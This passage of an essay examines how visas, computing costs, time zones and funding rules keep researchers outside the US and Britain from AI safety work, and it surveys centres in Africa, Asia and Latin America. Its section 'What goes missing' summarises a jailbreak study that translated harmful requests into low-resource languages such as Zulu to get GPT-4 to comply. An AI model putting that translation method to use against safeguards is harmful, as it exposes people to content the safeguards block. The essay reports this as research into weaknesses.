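The H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, matters most to Indians. People born in India accounted for 71% of the petitions approved in the 2024 fiscal year, and people born in China for about 12%, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with certain new petitions. The usual cost is $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. The order generally exempted renewals and foreign students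 already in the country, so it mainly affected employers hiring people who lived abroad.

A judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. The government could charge it again from 12 June until 24 July, when an appeals court denied its request for a stay (University of Michigan International Center, 2026). Trump extended the order for another year in September, and later that month a second judge, in California, blocked both the original order and the extension. Employers do not have to pay under these rulings, but the government has appealed, so a laboratory making an offer today can't be sure what a visa will cost next spring.

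The California judge objected that the agencies had not given notice of the rule or invited comments. The government had begun that process for a permanent fee in August, about a month before the ruling. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000 new visas. A rule made this way would meet the procedural objection, but not the one about taxes.

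Universities and some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit. A safety nonprofit that qualified would avoid the proposed fee, but an AI company would not. For the same $103,265, a funder could support a researcher in a cheaper country for almost 26 months at $4,000 a month.

Established researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit. It requires evidence such as prizes, influential publications or experience judging other people's research. Beginners have the best reason to move, but few of them have such evidence.

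### Britain and other destinations

Britain is easier for all three. Its Global Talent visa lets researchers come without a job offer if an approved body endorses them as leaders or potential leaders in their field. A programme can use the Government Authorised Exchange route, which covers training and fellowships of up to one or two years under an approved sponsor. Ordinary employees need a sponsoring company and, under the rules of July 2025, usually a salary of at least £41,700.

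Another British visa, the High Potential Individual visa, can favour some countries even though its rules don't mention nationality. It admits recent graduates of highly ranked foreign universities, and the first list, in 2022, included none in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. A Nigerian with a degree from MIT could apply, but one with a first-class degree from Ibadan could not. Vanguard reports that Britain also restricted visas for students from selected African countries in 2026.

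| Route | Nigerian | Indian | Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| US visitor or exchange visa | Suspended, with few exceptions | Open, with an interview | Open, with an interview |
| US H-1B visa | Open; courts have blocked the $100,000 fee | Open; courts have blocked the $100,000 fee | Open; courts have blocked the $100,000 fee |
| British visit of up to six months | Needs a visa | Needs a visa | Needs only an online authorisation |
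| British Global Talent visa | Open with an endorsement | Open with an endorsement | Open with an endorsement |

"Open" means only that someone may apply. Consulates refuse many applicants, and a visa can take too long to arrive in time for a fellowship. In 2022 the wait for a visitor visa interview at some US consulates in India was longer than a year.

Other countries are competing for the same people. Canada lets foreign researchers work at a public university for 120 days without a work permit, which is enough time for a summer project. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that does not require an employer.

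### Conferences people couldn't reach

Visa problems affected AI conferences well before 2026. In 2018 Canada refused visas to dozens of people due to attend Black in AI, a workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal. A year later it refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers before the Vancouver conference, then reversed some of the refusals after publicity. Those refused had invitations, and some had papers to present.

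The International Conference on Learning Representations responded by choosing Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting. The pandemic forced that meeting online, and the conference was not held in Africa until 2023, when it met in Kigali. Rwanda issues visas on arrival to people of every nationality. The 2026 conference was in Rio de Janeiro.

In 2025, NeurIPS held its main meeting in San Diego, with an official second site in Mexico City, and endorsed an independent meeting in Copenhagen. The Mexico City site helped people who could not get into the United States, but Nigerians, Indians and Brazilians needed a Mexican visa at the time unless they already held one from a country such as the United States. Splitting the conference also meant that people in Mexico City could not run into possible collaborators in San Diego.

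A residential fellowship has more to lose from a refusal than a conference does, because it may be left with an empty place. Suppose a candidate would do work of value *v* if they came, and the consulate refuses them with probability *p*. A local candidate would certainly come and do work of value *w*. If nobody can fill the place late, the programme does better with the foreign candidate only when

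*v*(1 − *p*) > *w*

With a 40% chance of refusal, the foreign candidate has to be 67% better. But if the programme lets people work remotely after a refusal, and remote work is worth a share *r* of work on site, the condition becomes

*v*(1 − *p* + *pr*) > *w*

At *r* = 0.8, the foreign candidate needs to be only about 9% better. Under the American suspension, *p* is close to 1 for most Nigerians, and the required advantage rises to 25%. A remote option therefore helps even candidates who never use it, because it makes them a safer choice. MATS limits remote places to exceptional candidates, so much of the disadvantage remains.

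### Barriers that remain after someone goes remote

Researchers can rent computing from anywhere, but it is priced in dollars. One advanced processor at $2.50 an hour costs $1,800 for a month of continuous use. That is more than four times the basic monthly stipend of a government-funded doctoral student in India, which is ₹37,000, or about $400. Even at the Indian government's subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour, a month costs ₹46,800, which is more than the stipend. The $24,000 of computing that MATS gives each fellow would run nearly five such processors continuously for twelve weeks at the commercial rate. A remote fellowship that pays a stipend but provides no computing budget will push people towards theory whether or not they are suited to it.

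Access to commercial models is less of an obstacle for Nigeria, India and Brazil, which are all on the lists of supported countries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. China, Russia and Iran are on neither list. In 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. A researcher in Beijing can study excellent Chinese open-weight models but can't easily repeat an experiment on Claude. An independent check from China would be valuable because it would come from outside the network.

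The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers inspect and alter the internal workings of large open-weight models over the internet, which a subscription to a model does not allow. Northeastern University runs the service with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. The models run on the service's own machines, so researchers do not need to be near the processors, at least for models whose weights are public.

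Employment and charity laws also make it harder to fund researchers abroad. An organisation without a branch in Brazil can hire a contractor there, but if it treats the contractor like an employee, it may owe back taxes and benefits. It can instead pay an intermediary, typically about $600 a month, to employ the person on its behalf. That fee is small compared with a Californian salary, but it adds 15% to a grant of $4,000 a month. In India, nonprofits need government registration to accept foreign donations, and since 2020 they have not been allowed to pass that money on to other organisations, so a foreign funder can't give one Indian group a large grant to distribute among smaller ones.

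Time zones divide the world differently from visas. Two people who both work from nine to five local time share eight working hours minus the time difference, or none if the difference is eight hours or more.

| Researcher's city | Hours shared with London | Hours shared with Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 7 | 0 |
| Cape Town | 6 | 0 |
| Nairobi | 5 | 0 |
| São Paulo | 5 | 3 |
| Bengaluru | 2.5 | 0 |
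| Singapore | 0 | 0 |

These are winter hours. People can start early or finish late, so a weekly meeting at 7 p.m. is manageable. A large time difference is more of a problem for quick questions. A beginner in Lagos who gets stuck at ten in the morning could ask a supervisor in London straight away, but would have to wait until evening to ask one in Berkeley. London is therefore a much better partner than California for most of Africa, even for people who never travel to London.

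### Access to unreleased models

AI companies share some evidence only with people they trust. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research.

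Outsiders could not have made that estimate from published papers, and they cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Such access depends on trust, which is easier to build nearby. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators need to see models' internals, training methods and documentation as well as their answers. They suggest protecting companies' secrets with controlled remote connections, legal agreements or secure rooms on the company's premises. Only the secure rooms require a visa, so if companies come to insist on them, only people who can enter the United States or Britain will be able to evaluate the most dangerous systems.

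Governments have negotiated some access of their own. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. UK AISI also has a San Francisco office, which puts its staff close to these companies. A poorer country's institute would struggle to afford one.

### Centres elsewhere

Centres outside the United States and Britain range from volunteer groups to national institutes. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, led by the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu, trains African researchers and supports their work on the risks of advanced AI, with a strong emphasis on governance. Kenya is also a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes, so people at ILINA work near a government that takes part in the international discussions.

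AI Safety South Africa, which began as a group in Cape Town, runs courses and gives researchers somewhere to work together. One of its founders, Benjamin Sturgeon, led *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether AI assistants leave people in control of their own decisions, for example by asking what users want before acting and leaving important choices to them. Two of Sturgeon's three co-authors were based in other countries. A small centre can do this kind of work well because it requires access to commercial models and good judgement about what to measure, but no large cluster of processors. The University of Cape Town also hosts an African hub on AI safety, peace and security, with Canadian and British development money.

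Most groups in Latin America are still at the recruiting stage. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub works with students in Argentina, and Condor Camp has introduced talented Brazilian students to careers in the field. These groups can find people cheaply, but a year later a good student needs a supervisor and a salary, and may find neither closer than London.

Governments in Asia have more money. Singapore put S$50 million into a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, and two years later made it the national AI safety institute. Singapore also has an independent safety hub with desks and events, so part of what Kokotajlo proposed in 2020 now exists, though MIRI never moved there. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners rather than one large laboratory. That suits a country with good departments in many cities, but researchers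 lose some of the daily contact that a shared building provides. A Global South network on AI safety followed in February 2026, the month of New Delhi's international AI summit, and is too new to judge by its research.

The best example of these institutes working together is a joint exercise led by Singapore and published in 2025. Institutes and partners from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that automated judges were not reliable enough to replace people who spoke the language. Each team could work in its own country, whereas a single institute in London would have had to hire or borrow speakers of all ten languages.

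Grants can support researchers who cannot move to another country. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with £15 million. With partners including Canada's institute, Amazon, Anthropic and later OpenAI, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects in eight countries. Grants can reach £1 million, and some include access to computing. Researchers do not have to move to Britain, so a hub can support work elsewhere without first creating a new hub there. However, the projects are in only eight countries, and researchers need an institution that can receive the grant.

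### Masakhane and African languages

Machine translation is the clearest example of a large problem that the main centres neglected. People in Africa speak about 2,000 languages, but in 2018 only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at five major conferences on language technology were African. Commercial translation software supported few African languages and translated them badly.

In 2019 two South African engineers, Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, started Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. It grew quickly after that year's Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine learning researchers in Nairobi, and then worked almost entirely online. Volunteers talked in a chat group and at weekly video meetings. Newcomers loaded text in their own language into a notebook of ready-made code and trained a first translation model on processors that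 Google provided free. People who had never studied machine learning could help by translating, editing or judging quality.

In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) report that the volunteers produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and that speakers checked the output for about a third of them. Automatic scores are often misleading for languages with little data, so checks by people who knew the languages were an important part of the work.

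The collaboration went on to show that developers who lacked training data in a language could do better than starting with a model trained on English, the usual choice. For *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), Adelani, Neubig and colleagues had speakers label names of people, places and organisations in news text in 20 African languages, then compared different starting languages. Choosing the best one for each target language, often another African language, raised accuracy by an average of 14 points over starting with English. Researchers in California could in principle have run that comparison, but nobody had the data, and few people there had a reason to collect it.

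Masakhane is good evidence that strangers in many countries can do useful research together without a hub, but it had favourable conditions. The work divided naturally by language, it needed so little computing that members could get it free, and they had a personal reason to volunteer. Some of the later papers had senior authors at universities in Europe and North America, and members could meet at the Indaba. Work on hidden goals in the largest models divides less easily and costs far more.

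### What goes missing

Neglected languages are a safety problem for everyone, because an attacker can choose the language in which a model is weakest. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used ordinary translation software to put harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried all four languages succeeded with 79%. A good score in English, or a good average over all languages, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

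However, the people who discovered this worked at Brown University in Rhode Island and did not need to speak Zulu. The hubs had overlooked the problem, but a few outsiders exposed it with translation software. Fixing it is harder, because someone has to write training examples and judge whether the answers are safe.

Local harms can be just as hard to see from a distance. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, although the site had millions of users in Myanmar and people were using it to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people inciting violence there. This was a company's staffing failure, not a failure of alignment research, but it shows what can happen when nobody who understands the language is in a position to raise the alarm.

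Caste is a more recent example. Standard American tests of bias cover race and gender but not caste. When MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5 in 2025 on 105 sentences about caste in India, the model completed 76% of them with the stereotype. The test set came from researchers at Oxford led by Khyati Khandelwal, who is from India. So people can use local knowledge at a hub as well as at home, if they can get in.

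The loss of talent is well documented in mathematics, where Olympiad contestants from poor countries went on to produce much less than rivals with equal scores. In alignment, the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the MATS participants who worked remotely because of visas, and nobody has counted the people who never applied.

Beyond this, claims about the losses are conjecture. People from other intellectual traditions might define good behaviour in an AI system differently, or notice a mistake that everyone in Berkeley shares. That hope is reasonable, since a field this young could easily have settled on the wrong questions. But there is no example of a central alignment problem that stayed unsolved because the person who would have solved it was in a city such as Lagos, and it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence of one.

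### The case for keeping mentors where they are

One objection to supervising students abroad is that the field is short of supervisors, and most of them live near Berkeley or London, which already have more good applicants than places. Teaching students abroad leaves supervisors less time for local students, who would probably learn more from each hour.

The numbers give this reply some force. Programmes for newcomers are already so selective that adding more applicants improves the average fellow only slightly. If applicants' ability follows a bell curve and a programme admits the best share *p*, the average person admitted is

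φ(*z*)/*p*

standard deviations above the average applicant, where *z* is the cut-off and φ(*z*) the height of the curve at that point. For summer 2026 MATS took about 120 of 2,200 applicants, which gives 2.03. With another 1,100 applicants of the same quality, the figure would be 2.19. Real selection is less accurate than this, so the true gain would be smaller than 0.17 of a standard deviation. It could easily disappear if the 40 or so newcomers who won places needed much more of their mentors' time because they were remote.

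But the calculation assumes that the missing applicants resemble the current ones. They would add more if they brought a language or expertise that the programme lacked, because without them it would have nobody who could do that work. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of mentors, but senior researchers outside the safety network could supervise people nearby without taking mentors away from students in Berkeley.

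Sending every promising student to the hubs would also deprive places like Nairobi and São Paulo of future supervisors, leaving the next cohort there with no mentors nearer than London. A centre needs only a few experienced people to fix this, but somebody has to train them first. For now, that may mean a year in London followed by a paid post at home, with the same supervisor advising remotely.
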